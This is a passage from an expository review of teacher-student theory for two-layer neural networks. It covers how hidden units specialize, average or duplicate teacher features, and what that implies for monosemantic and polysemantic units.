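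Previous work had found that students forget most when the tasks are moderately similar. Specialization explains this. After the first task, one unit carries what the student has learned and the other is free. If the second task is very different, the student uses the free unit for it and leaves the first unit intact. If the tasks are nearly the same, the student can reuse the first unit with little change. If they are moderately similar, the student reuses the first unit but has to change it, which worsens its performance on the first task.

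In a student that didn't specialize, both units serve the first task, so neither is free for the second. Training on the second task changes both, and forgetting simply decreases as the tasks become more similar. Jarvis and colleagues found this in runs with N = 10,000 and two student units. They could also produce the same pattern in a specialized student by initializing the second task's output weights to large, unequal values, which pushes the student to reuse the unit that learned the first task.

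Jarvis and colleagues repeated the comparison with MNIST. The first task was to classify five of the ten digits, and the second was to classify five digits, of which anywhere from none to all were also in the first task. Different starting weights again produced the two shapes of forgetting curve, but the researchers describe the agreement as qualitative.

Whether the student specializes on the first task matters for elastic weight consolidation, a common method for reducing forgetting. The method estimates how important each weight was for the first task and, during the second, penalizes changes to the important ones with strength ξ. After a specialized first task, ξ = 0.01 and ξ = 0.0001 both gave low errors on both tasks, because the penalty fixed the used unit and left the other free. After an unspecialized first task, the two units were equally important, so the penalty could not separate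 them. With ξ = 1 the student kept the first task but could not learn the second, and with ξ = 10⁻⁶ it learned the second but forgot the first.

### Same data, different units

The data alone determine whether units specialize only when an unspecialized student cannot reach zero error. In the committee machine with two sigmoidal units and two perpendicular teacher units, the unspecialized student's error cannot fall below 0.0058. Separating the units reduces the error further, and gradient descent does this given enough fresh examples. The starting weights and training method then affect only when the units specialize, but a finite training run may stop before they do. Two networks trained on the same million examples could therefore differ, one with monosemantic units and the other still on the plateau.

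With a spare unit and trainable output weights, zero error no longer implies specialization. If the teacher has one unit with output weight 1, two student units that both copy it make no error as long as their output weights add up to 1. The student may use 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or anything in between. At any of these solutions the gradient is zero, so further examples from the same teacher cannot move the student to another, and the starting weights determine which one it keeps. The redundant units are still monosemantic, so the example shows that data do not determine how many units carry a feature, but not that data leave open whether a unit mixes several features.

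## Students with fewer or more units than the teacher

A student with as many units as the teacher can give every teacher unit a unit of its own. A narrower student must use some of its units to represent several teacher units, or leave some teacher units out. *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* (Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues, 2023) works out which is better for sigmoidal units. It gives the superposition of features as one reason to study narrow students, so the connection to polysemantic units comes partly from the paper itself.

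The teacher has M erf units with perpendicular weight vectors of length one, and the inputs are Gaussian. The student has K units and also trains its output weights a_i. The loss is the expected squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs, with no factor of 1/2 and no division by the number of units, so a student that always outputs zero has a loss of M/3.

### One unit for several features

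Suppose first that the student has a single unit. For a fixed length of its weight vector, the loss can be stationary only if a certain function of the overlap has the same value for every teacher unit. That function never takes the same value twice, so all the overlaps must be equal. The student's vector then points along the sum of the teacher's vectors. Şimşek and colleagues prove this for erf, tanh, softplus and ReLU units, and for erf they also find the exact solution. When one student unit averages ℓ teacher units, its vector has length 1/√(2ℓ − 1), its output weight is ℓ, and the loss is

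D(ℓ) = (2/π) · [ ℓ · arcsin(1/2) − ℓ² · arcsin(1/(2ℓ)) ].

| Teacher units averaged (ℓ) | Loss D(ℓ) | Added by the last teacher unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.0232 | 0.0232 |
| 3 | 0.0406 | 0.0174 |
| 4 | 0.0568 | 0.0162 |
| 10 | 0.1489 | 0.0152 |

These losses are small because the averaging unit reproduces the linear part of the teacher's sum exactly. Its short weight vector keeps the potential in the nearly straight middle of the erf curve, and its large output weight restores the scale. The error comes only from the cubic and higher parts, and adds about 0.015 to the loss per teacher unit. Leaving out a teacher unit also loses its linear part and adds 1/3, about 20 times as much.

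### Copying some units and averaging the rest

A student with several units can divide the teacher's units into groups, one for each student unit. Each student unit then copies the teacher unit in its group, or averages them if there are several. Şimşek and colleagues call this a copy-average configuration and prove that, for erf units, every such configuration is a critical point, where the gradient of the loss is zero.

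In the proof, units with perpendicular weight vectors have independent potentials, and erf is an odd function, so the product of two such units' outputs averages to zero. The groups therefore don't interact, and each student unit's weights already solve the single-unit problem for its own group.

The best copy-average configuration has K − 1 student units that each copy one teacher unit, and one that averages the remaining M − K + 1. The table shows that including a teacher unit in some group always gives a lower loss than leaving it out, and that each additional member adds less loss as the group grows. So whenever two groups both have more than one member, moving members from one to the other until one student unit copies a single teacher unit lowers the loss. For example, two student units that cover four teacher units have a loss of 0.0464 if they average two each, but 0.0406 if one copies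 a single unit and the other averages three.

Take K = 2 and M = 3. The best copy-average student has the weight vectors

w_1 = v_1 with a_1 = 1,  and  w_2 = (v_2 + v_3)/√6 with a_2 = 2,

and the following overlaps:

| | Teacher unit 1 | Teacher unit 2 | Teacher unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unit 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Student unit 2 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Its loss is 0.0232. A student that used one unit for all three teacher units and switched the other off would have a loss of 0.0406, and one that copied two teacher units and ignored the third would have a loss of 0.333.

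If teacher units stand for features, student unit 1 is monosemantic and student unit 2 is as polysemantic as a unit with two features can be. When the teacher's potentials u_2 and u_3 are both 1, the combined output of those two teacher units is 1.37. When the potentials are 2 and 0, it is 0.95. Student unit 2 has the same potential in both cases, so it contributes 1.17 each time.

When the student and teacher each have two units, both student units have the vector (v_1 + v_2)/√6 on the plateau, but they can still separate. A student with only one unit also combines v_1 and v_2, but it has no second unit to separate from, so more data cannot make its unit monosemantic.

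Averaging adds so little error partly because the student only has to match the teacher's summed output, without identifying which feature was present. The result is therefore weak evidence about networks whose later layers need the features separately.

### What gradient flow finds

The theorem compares copy-average configurations only with each other, so a different kind of student could still have a lower loss. To see where training ends, Şimşek and colleagues simulated gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimal steps on the expected loss, from 20 random starts for each combination of K and M. With K = 2 and M = 3 it ended in the configuration above. For K = 8, 12 and 16 the end point depended on the ratio of the widths:

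| Student width | Where gradient flow ended | State with the lower loss |
|---|---|---|
| K below about 0.46 M | Best copy-average state in all runs | Copy-average |
| About 0.46 M to 0.6 M | Either state, depending on the start | Copy-average |
| About 0.6 M to 0.75 M | "Perturbed copy" state in all runs | Copy-average |
| Above about 0.75 M | "Perturbed copy" state in all runs | Perturbed copy |

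In the perturbed copy state, each student unit approximately copies a different teacher unit, and no unit averages a group. In the third row, every run ended in the worse of the two states. For example, a student with 12 units should reach the copy-average state from every initialization if the teacher has 30 units, but never if the teacher has 18.

It may seem strange that K copies can be a good answer when M − K teacher units have no copy, since each missing unit should cost 1/3. The perturbations must therefore do some work. A hand-built state (not taken from Şimşek and colleagues) shows how this is possible. Let each student vector be

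w_i = v_i + (1/K) · (sum of the teacher vectors without a copy),

with all output weights equal to 1. Each student unit now carries a small piece of every missing teacher unit, and over the whole layer the pieces add up to the correct linear part. For K = 8 and M = 9 this student has a loss of 0.0208, slightly below the 0.0232 of the best copy-average state. For K = 2 and M = 3 the same construction gives 0.036, which is worse than 0.0232, because two units are too few for the errors of the separate pieces to average out. For large K, the construction beats the copy-average state when K is more than about 0.77 M. This is close to the observed 0.75, so the mechanism is probably the right one.

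In the hand-built student with eight units, 98.5% of the variation in each unit's potential comes from its own teacher unit and 1.5% from the ninth teacher unit. All eight units are monosemantic by any reasonable standard, but the network represents nine features. Someone who examined the units one at a time would find eight features and miss the ninth, which exists only as a weak pattern across the layer.

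The student reaches the copy-average state through a process similar to the plateau at equal widths. With M = 64 and K = 2, 4 or 8, all student units first approach the single-unit solution, which averages all 64 teacher units. Then K − 1 of them each turn towards one teacher unit or its negative, which is equivalent for an odd activation function if the output weight also changes sign. The last unit initially has negative overlaps with the teacher units that the others have learned, and these overlaps slowly decay to zero.

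Şimşek and colleagues prove that copy-average configurations are critical points and that the one with K − 1 copies is the best of them. They observed the end points of gradient flow and the thresholds but did not prove them. They also computed the curvature of the loss at the best copy-average point for M = K + 1, K + 2 and K + 3, and found that the point changes from a minimum to a saddle as K grows, which explains why training moves nearly matched students away from it. They only conjecture that the copy-average state is the best of all possible students when K is small enough relative to M.

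For ReLU units, copy-average configurations are not exact critical points, because the product of two perpendicular units' outputs no longer averages to zero. The simulations still found similar states. With K = 4, the best student that gradient flow found for M = 8 and M = 16 was close to copying three teacher units and averaging the rest, while for M = 5 it was a perturbed copy. The averaging unit had a negative overlap with the copied teacher units. Some ReLU runs did not converge, and Şimşek and colleagues report only those that did. In *On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques*, a separate calculation for K = 2 and M = 3, Straat and Biehl (2019) also found one student unit that mainly copies one teacher unit and another that mixes the remaining two equally.

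Averaging several teacher units into one student unit gives a much higher loss for ReLU units than for sigmoidal ones. By the formula of Şimşek and colleagues, the loss when a single unit replaces ten teacher units is 7.2 for ReLU and 0.15 for erf. The constant and quadratic parts of the ten ReLU units add up, and a single unit cannot match them and the linear part at the same time.

### What spare units do

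When K is larger than M and the labels are noise-free, the student can reach zero error. Each of the K − M extra units can then either copy a teacher unit that another student unit already copies or switch off. Straat and Biehl compared the two activation functions for K = 3 and M = 2, with all output weights fixed at 1, by solving the differential equations for the overlaps at a small learning rate.

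In the erf student, two units each copied a teacher unit, and the third shrank to a vector of length zero. In the ReLU student, one unit copied the first teacher unit, and the other two both pointed along the second, each with about half its length. Both students reached zero error. The ReLU solution works because

max(0, x) = max(0, ax) + max(0, bx)

whenever a and b are positive and add up to 1. Any such split is equally good, so the division is arbitrary. For erf there is no such identity, since half the potential does not give half the output, and two full copies would give twice the teacher's output. As long as the output weights are fixed at 1, a surplus erf unit can only do harm, and gradient descent removes it.

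Noise in the labels makes the surplus units costly. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, added random noise of variance σ² to the teacher's output and calculated the error at which training levels off. For erf units, output weights of 1 and a small learning rate η, it is

ε_g ≈ (ησ²/2π) · [ (K − M) + M/√3 ].

In an erf student with more units than the teacher (K > M), each surplus unit adds 1.7 times as much error as a useful one. A surplus unit has no teacher unit to match, but the noise in every example keeps changing its weights, and this changes the student's output. With M = 2, going from two student units to five raises the final error by a factor of 3.6. In experiments, the error of ReLU students also grew in proportion to K − M, although every student unit overlapped with some teacher unit, without the one-to-one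 matching of the erf student. Weight decay did not help, and using images of handwritten digits as inputs gave the same dependence on K.

The result reverses for erf students that also train their output weights. Goldt and colleagues looked at a student with five units that had learned from two teacher units. Two of the student units had aligned with one teacher unit and three with the other, and within each group the output weights added up to approximately the teacher's output weight. None of the units was idle. With a single teacher unit whose output weight is v*, the final error is

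ε_g ≈ η(σv*)² / (2√3 · πK),

which falls as the student gets wider. Goldt and colleagues describe this as averaging several noisy estimates of the same teacher unit, and call it the denoising solution. The formula is also exactly what a single unit would give with a learning rate of η/K. The reason is that each copy has an output weight of about v*/K, which makes both its updates and their effect on the output K times smaller. So the benefit may have less to do with independent estimates than with smaller steps.

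When both layers are trained, the final error of ReLU and linear students stays roughly constant as K grows. Goldt and colleagues suggest that this is because the students' units don't specialize. They started these students from small random weights, and Jarvis and colleagues later showed that some starting weights can make a ReLU student specialize. A better solution for linear students has equal, scaled-down output weights and is a fixed point of training, but gradient descent did not find it from random weights.

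Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021) showed in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* that a student can reach the denoising solution without trained output weights. They fixed the student's output weights at M/K times those of a student with the teacher's width. With K = 4 and M = 2, two erf units copied each teacher unit, and with noisy labels the final error again fell roughly as 1/K.

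| Student units | Output weights | What the extra units do | Final ε_g with noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erf | Fixed at 1 | Switch off, or follow the noise | Rises with K − M |
| Erf | Fixed, smaller by M/K | Copy a teacher unit | Falls roughly as 1/K |
| Erf | Trained | Copy a teacher unit | Falls roughly as 1/K |
| ReLU | Fixed at 1 | Share teacher units | Rises with K − M |
| ReLU | Trained | No clean groups of copies | Stays about constant |

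Extra erf units remain active only if the output layer lets several copies add up to one teacher unit. A ReLU unit can scale its own contribution through the length of its weight vector, so several ReLU units can add up to one teacher unit without relying on the output layer.

### Aligned but redundant

If teacher units stand for features, the redundant copies in the denoising solution are still monosemantic. They do worse on the causal check, because switching off one of three equal copies removes only a third of the feature's effect on the output. A researcher who tested only one copy could underestimate how much the network relies on the feature.

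Redundancy also changes how quickly the units become pure. If K = M, the error of an erf student falls exponentially once its units have specialized. Richert and colleagues found that with two copies per teacher unit, it falls only as 1/t², where t is again the number of examples per input dimension. Suppose that two student units both copy v_1, and one of them deviates from it by a small vector δ while the other deviates by −δ. To first order the deviations cancel in the sum of the two outputs, so the output changes only by an amount proportional to δ², and the error by δ⁴. The gradient is then proportional to δ³, and

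dδ/dt = −c · δ³

has solutions that shrink as 1/√t. Inserting this into δ⁴ gives the observed 1/t². If δ points along v_2, one copy of the first teacher unit also responds slightly to the second, and the other copy responds to it with the opposite sign. Reducing this contamination tenfold takes a hundred times as many examples, although the network's error is by then extremely small.

Richert and colleagues also found that the plateau before specialization lasts K/M times as long as in a student of the teacher's width, because the smaller output weights slow learning. The error on the plateau doesn't depend on K. Goldt and colleagues found another delay in large students when both layers were trained. These students sometimes stayed for a long time in a state where their units were distributed unevenly among the teacher units. The uneven distribution raises the error only slightly, so the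 gradient away from this state is weak.

### Spare units and local minima

For ReLU students, having one or two more units than the teacher can determine whether the units align with the teacher. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, solved the gradient flow equations for a teacher with 17 perpendicular units, from 10,000 random starts for each student width. The data were noiseless and unlimited, so every failure came from training.

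| Student units | Runs that reached zero error | Runs with one reversed unit | Runs with two | Runs with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 13.1% | 27.5% | 29.1% | 18.9% |
| 18 | 59.3% | 0% | 2.1% | 10.8% |
| 19 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.05% | 0.3% |

A reversed unit has a negative overlap with its teacher unit, as in the reversed state of the ReLU machine at equilibrium, but here only some units are reversed. The other units change their directions to compensate, which removes the gradient that would turn the reversed unit around. The compensation also makes the aligned units less pure, since each now carries a small part of another unit's feature. An extra unit lets the student escape this minimum. Huang and colleagues started students at one of these minima, added an inactive unit and disturbed the weights slightly. The students then moved away, whereas without the extra unit they returned.

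Minima with two or more reversed units persist at K = 18, in a form that uses the additional unit and does not exist at K = 17. The exact percentages are uncertain, because in the same paper's comparison of training methods, plain gradient descent reached zero error in only 64% of runs at K = 18 and 78% at K = 19. The direction of the effect is the same in both sets of runs.

Perpendicular teacher vectors may also make the results look better than they would with other teachers. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026), students reached the global minimum most often when the teacher's units were as dissimilar as possible.

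### A dense student of a sparse language model

Teachers in these theories are random vectors. *Sparse Transformer* replaces them with units that a language model learned from text. The model has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each layer contains a block of 8,192 ReLU units, and for each word, all but the eight most active are set to zero. This forces the units to specialize. In a test, another language model described each of 100 units and used the description to predict which new passages would activate the unit. Its predictions were correct 87% of the time, compared with 61% for units from a model without the restriction that predicts text equally well.

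The researchers used the block in one of the middle layers as the teacher. They trained a student block of 1,024 ordinary ReLU units solely to reproduce the teacher's outputs from the same inputs, with no limit on how many of the student's units could be active. The student's remaining error was about 8% of the normalizing scale.

*Sparse Transformer* relates teacher and student units by their activity. For each teacher unit, it averages the activity of every student unit over the inputs on which the teacher unit is active, then scales these averages to sum to one. Roughly 20 of the 1,024 student units account for 80% of this total. With the roles reversed, about 150 teacher units account for 80% of the total for a student unit. One student unit, for example, combined a teacher unit for body parts with others for time expressions and for verbs after "they".

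For networks of given sizes, the number of student units linked to each teacher unit determines the average number of teacher units linked to each student unit. If each of 8,192 teacher units is linked to 20 student units, there are about 164,000 links, or 160 per student unit. The 20 is therefore the informative number. It could have been 1, as in a copy-average student, or several hundred, if the student had spread each feature evenly.

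The weights give separate evidence that the student's units are averages. For each student unit, the researchers averaged the teacher's weight vectors, weighted by the mass that each teacher unit contributes, and compared the result with the student unit's own vector. The cosine similarity was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the assignment. So a polysemantic unit's weight vector is at least partly a weighted average of the weight vectors of the features it mixes, like the averaging unit in the theory, although a cosine of 0.60 leaves most of the vector's squared length unexplained.

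Teacher units that are often active together tend to share student units. The distance between two teacher units' distributions over the student, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.29 for pairs that strongly co-occur and 0.44 for pairs that tend not to be active together. The theory does not cover this case because it assumes Gaussian inputs, which make the potentials of perpendicular teacher units independent.

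The main prediction of the erf theory fails here. A student with an eighth of the teacher's units is far below the threshold of 0.46, so a copy-average student would have 1,023 units that each copy one teacher unit and a single unit that averages the other 7,169. Instead, the typical student unit is polysemantic, and each feature belongs to about 20 overlapping groups. At least three differences between the two settings could explain this:

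- The teacher returns 256 numbers instead of one, and each of its units adds its own vector to them. A unit that averaged 7,169 teacher units would add the same vector whichever of them was active.
- Only eight teacher units are active at a time. Two features that share a student unit therefore rarely interfere, which is the usual condition for superposition.
- The input has only 256 dimensions, so 8,192 weight vectors cannot be perpendicular, and the student's units cannot avoid overlapping with many of them.

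The measure also differs from an overlap. A student unit with no limit on its activity may be active on a large share of inputs, and teacher units that are often active then contribute mass to it whether or not it is selective for them. The figure of 150 may therefore overstate how many features a student unit responds to, and it is not directly comparable with the shares of variation that R and S give. The experiment covers one layer of one small model, and a student trained directly on text might divide the features differently from one trained to copy a block that had already separated them.

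## Networks as wide as their input: learning the function before the units

Most of the committee machines that have been solved have far fewer hidden units than inputs. In practice, hidden layers are often at least as wide as their input, like the layers of 8,192 units on 256 inputs in *Sparse Transformer*. If K grows in proportion to N, the number of weights grows as N², so the number of examples P must also grow as N² to keep α = P/(NK) fixed. With that much data, a student can learn a large part of the teacher's function while none of its units resembles a teacher unit.

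Counting shows why. Write the teacher's output as

y = a_1 g(u_1) + … + a_K g(u_K),

where a_i is the output weight of teacher unit i and the squares of the output weights add up to 1. In the standard committee machine, each a_i is then 1/√K. The Hermite expansion splits the output into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, and each part depends on the teacher's weights through a different set of numbers. The counts below are for N = 200.

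| Part of the output | What determines it | How many numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The weighted sum of the teacher's vectors | 200 |
| Quadratic | The weighted sum of the products of pairs of entries of each vector | 20,100 |
| Cubic | The weighted sum of the products of triples of entries | 1,353,400 |

With K = 100, the teacher has 20,000 weights. A student with about 20,000 examples has far more data than it needs to learn the linear part of the teacher's function and roughly enough for the quadratic part. It has far too little for the cubic part, unless it uses the fact that the cubic part's 1.35 million coefficients are all determined by the same 20,000 weights. Using this fact amounts to finding the teacher's units.

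Cui, Krzakala and Zdeborová studied the first steps of this sequence in *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (2023). When P grows in proportion to N, linear methods are already Bayes-optimal, so a neural network cannot beat them. When P grows as N², kernel methods, which fit a linear combination of fixed functions of the input, can learn only a quadratic approximation of the teacher. A neural network can do better because its hidden units can adapt.

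### Quadratic units never need to specialize

If the activation is the square of the potential, the student can learn the whole function without finding the teacher's units. For two units, the identity

u_1² + u_2² = ((u_1 + u_2)/√2)² + ((u_1 − u_2)/√2)².

is the reason why the evenly mixed student described earlier, with one unit along v_1 + v_2 and the other along v_1 − v_2, makes no error.

With K units and equal output weights, the output depends on the weight vectors only through the sum of each vector's outer product with itself, and rotating the vectors among themselves leaves this sum unchanged. A rotation of K vectors has K(K − 1)/2 free angles. For N = 200 and K = 100, the student's 20,000 weights can therefore change in 4,950 independent directions without changing its output, so no amount of data can determine which of the resulting students matches the teacher unit by unit. The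 permutation symmetry of other committee machines is much less of an obstacle, because it only reorders the units, and aligned units stay aligned when reordered.

Maillard, Troiani and colleagues derived a closed formula for the Bayes-optimal error of quadratic networks when P grows as N² in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (2024). *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing* (2025) proves the formula rigorously for K different from N, with some additional noise that simplifies the argument. Maillard and colleagues also ran gradient descent from random weights on noiseless data. Each run seemed to end at a random student among all those that fit the examples, and averaging the predictions over many starts gave the Bayes-optimal error. Good prediction in these networks thus requires no alignment between units, and two students could compute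 exactly the same function without any of their units matching.

The rotation argument requires the rotated weights to be as plausible as the original ones, which is true for Gaussian weights but not for weights that can only be plus or minus one. If v_1 and v_2 have such entries, the entries of (v_1 + v_2)/√2 are 0 or ±√2, and a learner that knows the weights are binary can rule this vector out. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) predict in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* that networks with binary weights specialize whatever their activation function, while networks with Gaussian weights need an activation with more than a quadratic part. Constraints on the weights can therefore tie units to features even when the activation function does not.

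### The universal phase

Common activation functions have cubic or higher parts. In *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025; published in *Physical Review X* in 2026), Barbier, Camilli and colleagues solved the case of one hidden layer for nearly any activation function. Like Aubin and colleagues, they studied the Bayes-optimal learner.

Below a critical amount of data, α_sp, the student learns the linear part of the teacher fully and the quadratic part partially. The cubic and higher parts act as additional label noise. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase because the error doesn't depend on the distribution of the teacher's weights. Their simulations with binary and Gaussian weights both agreed with the same theory. The student does change its weights to fit the data, but it fits combinations of the teacher's weight vectors rather than the individual vectors.

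In this phase, the overlap of a student unit with any single teacher unit is only of order 1/√N. If the student has learned the quadratic part well enough for its vectors to lie in the span of the teacher's vectors, then with K = 100 each teacher unit accounts for about 1% of the variation in a student unit's potential. Barbier and colleagues call the teacher's hidden units features, so in their terms every student unit responds weakly to all the features.

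How much the student can learn in the universal phase depends on the activation function. For ReLU, the error falls steadily because the student can learn the quadratic part without aligning any unit, and this part accounts for about 0.080 of the 0.091 error that remains once the student knows the linear part. In narrow networks, the quadratic part instead makes the mixed state unstable and starts the specialization. An odd function such as tanh has no quadratic part, so the error stays constant up to α_sp and drops suddenly when the units specialize.

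### When the units align

For activation functions without a quadratic part, the theory becomes simple enough to solve by hand. Take Gaussian teacher weights, equal output weights and label noise of variance σ², and define

G(R) = (μ_3²/6) · R³ + (μ_4²/24) · R⁴ + …

G(1) is the error of a student that knows only the linear part, and G(1) − G(R) is the error of a student whose units have overlap R with their teacher units. The equilibrium value of R maximizes

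α · ln[ (σ² + G(1)) / (σ² + G(1) − G(R)) ] + R + ln(1 − R).

The logarithm on the left measures how much better the labels agree with the student when its units align, and R + ln(1 − R) is the entropy lost by aligning them. As in large sigmoidal machines, the entropy loss starts at order R² and the gain in agreement at order R³ or higher. The unspecialized state R = 0 therefore remains a local optimum for every α, and the transition is discontinuous.

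For purely cubic units, scaled so that G(R) = R³, and noise with a variance of 0.1, maximizing the expression gives α_sp ≈ 1.28. At this threshold, R jumps from 0 to about 0.86 and the error falls from 1 to about 0.37. As the noise goes to zero, the threshold approaches one example per weight, the same value Ahr and colleagues found for sigmoidal machines at zero temperature.

Unequal output weights split the transition. Barbier and colleagues find that units with larger output weights specialize earlier, because the labels contain a stronger signal about them. To see the size of the effect, suppose that half of the teacher's units have output weights three times as large as the other half. Solving the corresponding equations for cubic units with the same total output variance and noise gives these thresholds:

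| Output weights | Units that specialize | α | R just after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | All | 1.28 | 0.86 |
| Half three times as large | The strong half | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Half three times as large | The weak half | 1.84 | 0.72 |

Between 0.75 and 1.84 examples per weight, half of the student's units match single teacher units and the other half match none. The strong half produces 90% of the output variance, so the later transition lowers the error much less than the first. Barbier and colleagues observed the same pattern for tanh(2x) with N = 200 and K = 100, where the weak units specialized only at about ten examples per weight. If the output weights follow a continuous distribution, the thresholds also vary continuously, and units specialize one after another from strongest to weakest.

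The theory has limits that matter for monosemantic units. Barbier and colleagues assume that a student unit can align with at most one teacher unit. They justify this by arguing that the learner is optimal, but it means the theory could not reveal a state in which units settle on small groups of features. They also assume that the teacher's and student's outputs are jointly Gaussian, which simulations with N = 300 and K = 150 support well.

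Barbier and colleagues conjecture that the formula is exact for activations without a quadratic part, and they have a partial proof. With a quadratic part, the calculation needs an additional matrix integral, which may make the result only approximate. When they applied it to purely quadratic units with Gaussian weights and K smaller than about N, the equations seemed to predict some specialization, although the rigorous result shows there is none. The predicted free entropy (the negative of the free energy, up to scaling) differs from the rigorous value by at most about 1%, and they can't tell whether the cause is a flaw in the theory or numerical error. The prediction of how much data ReLU units need is therefore less certain than the one for tanh units.

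### Whether training finds the aligned state

Barbier and colleagues tested the theory with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws students at random from among those consistent with the data. They started the sampler at the teacher's weights, with N = 200 and K = 100. For both ReLU and tanh units, the error and the overlaps then followed the curves predicted for the specialized state. Because the sampler started at the teacher's weights, this shows that the specialized state exists and has the predicted error, but not that a learner could find it.

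When the sampler started from random weights, its error quickly fell to a plateau at the universal phase's value and stayed there. The test used ReLU units at six examples per weight and tanh units at five, where the specialized state was better. The time needed to leave the plateau grew exponentially with N. ADAM, a standard variant of gradient descent, could also find the specialized state, but the training time this took also grew exponentially with N. For binary weights, the sampler specialized only if it started at the teacher.

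A third kind of algorithm extends the message-passing method for quadratic networks to other activation functions. It runs in polynomial time and reaches the error of the universal phase for every α, but by construction it cannot specialize. Barbier and colleagues leave open whether any polynomial-time method can do better on these teachers. This resembles the gap between the ideal learner and message passing for threshold units at fixed K, except that here the evidence comes from simulations.

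The difficulty depends on the teacher's output weights. In the clear cases of exponential slowing, these weights were all equal or took a few discrete values. For Gaussian output weights, Barbier and colleagues saw no evidence that standard algorithms fail, though they describe these tests as inconclusive and ask for larger ones. Gaussian weights may be easier because the strongest units are easy to find and, once found, no longer obscure the weaker ones. Real features surely differ in importance, so the discrete cases may overstate the difficulty in practice.

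The stalled network has learned the best quadratic approximation of the teacher. It can look fully trained although none of its units is monosemantic, as also happens on the long plateaus of gradient descent with fresh examples.

### One feature at a time

Feature strengths can vary by far more than a factor of three. Nguyen and Barbier worked out the general case in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*. They order the teacher's units by output weight, from a_1 (strongest) to a_K (weakest), and ask which ones the ideal learner can recover from P examples. The squared output weight a_i² is the share of the output variance that feature i produces. Their analysis requires an activation function with no quadratic part.

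Their argument isolates one feature at a time:

1. Because P is much larger than N, ordinary regression recovers the linear part of the teacher almost perfectly, and the learner can subtract it.
2. The learner subtracts its best estimate of what all the features except feature i contribute to each label.
3. The error in this estimate remains. It is a sum of many small and nearly independent terms, so it acts like Gaussian noise with a variance equal to the learner's error ε.
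4. What is left is the problem of finding a single unit from P noisy examples, which has a known solution.

The solution depends on the signal-to-noise ratio

λ_i = (P/N) · a_i² / (σ² + ε).

The overlap R_i of the student's unit with teacher unit i is the value of R that maximizes

λ_i · G(R) + R + ln(1 − R).

The error ε is the sum of a_i² · [G(1) − G(R_i)] over all features, where R_i is the overlap for feature i. Since λ_i also depends on ε, one has to solve for the overlaps and the error together.

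For a purely cubic unit, the function to maximize is λR³ + R + ln(1 − R). It is zero at R = 0. Setting its derivative to zero gives 3λR(1 − R) = 1, so a second maximum appears at λ = 4/3, at

R = ½ · [1 + √(1 − 4/(3λ))].

At first this maximum is negative, so the best value is still R = 0. It becomes positive when λ exceeds 1.456, the minimum of [−R − ln(1 − R)]/R³, which occurs at R = 0.645. The ideal learner therefore learns nothing about the unit's direction below λ = 1.456, where R jumps from 0 to 0.645.

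| λ | R | Share of a student unit's potential due to its own feature |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.456 | 0 | 0% |
| Just above 1.456 | 0.645 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.789 | 62% |
| 3 | 0.873 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.965 | 93% |

Just above the threshold, most of the variation in the unit's potential comes from directions unrelated to the teacher or from tiny overlaps with many features other than its own. Each of these overlaps is only of order 1/√N, so the unit is a noisy detector of one feature rather than a polysemantic unit that responds strongly to two or three.

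Since λ_i depends on the noise that the other features cause, learning one feature makes the next easier to learn. Features that are still too weak to learn add noise for all the others. Nguyen and Barbier argue that a dataset from the full teacher is statistically equivalent to one from a smaller teacher with only the learnable features and noisier labels.

### Effective width

The number of features above the threshold is what Nguyen and Barbier call the effective width of the teacher. Suppose that the output weights fall as a power law, a_i proportional to i^(−b) with b > 1/2. Feature i is learnable if (P/N) · i^(−2b) exceeds some constant, so the effective width grows as

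(P/N)^(1/(2b))

until it reaches K. For b = 1, four times as much data doubles the number of learnable features. For b = 2, doubling it takes sixteen times as much.

Take a teacher with N = K = 1,000, cubic units, b = 1 and noise of variance 0.1. Solving the equations gives approximately:

| Examples | Examples per weight | Learnable features | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 0.25 | 28 | 0.037 |
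| 1 million | 1 | 60 | 0.017 |
| 4 million | 4 | 125 | 0.008 |

The number of learnable features slightly more than doubles from row to row because the falling error also reduces the noise. The weakest of the 1,000 features becomes learnable only at about 240 million examples. If all the features were equally important, they would all become learnable at about 1.3 million. The average number of examples per weight is therefore a poor guide to how many units can be monosemantic when some features matter much more than others.

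While some features are still below the threshold, each learned feature adds an error of order N/P and each unlearned feature adds its whole a_i². With power-law output weights, the totals from learned and unlearned features are of the same order, and the error falls as P^(1/(2b) − 1), which is 1/√P for b = 1. Once every feature is learnable, more data only refines the existing units, and the error falls as 1/P. In both cases, the error is proportional to the effective width times N/P.

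Nguyen and Barbier also used ADAM to train ordinary students, no wider than the teacher, on a teacher with tanh(2x) units, N = 200, K = 100 and b = 1. The error fell in inverse proportion to the student's width, as expected if each added unit learns one more feature, but beyond a critical width, wider students did worse. With two examples per teacher weight, a narrower student had a lower test error than one with all 100 units. According to Nguyen and Barbier, a student wider than the effective width uses its surplus units to fit features that the data cannot determine, and so fits noise.

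This seems to contradict Goldt and colleagues, whose erf students with trained output weights improved as they got wider. But their students saw each example only once and could not overfit, whereas Nguyen and Barbier trained theirs for 10,000 passes through a fixed data set. If the same happens with real features, an overly wide network would contain units that match no feature, because the data contain too little information about the remaining features.

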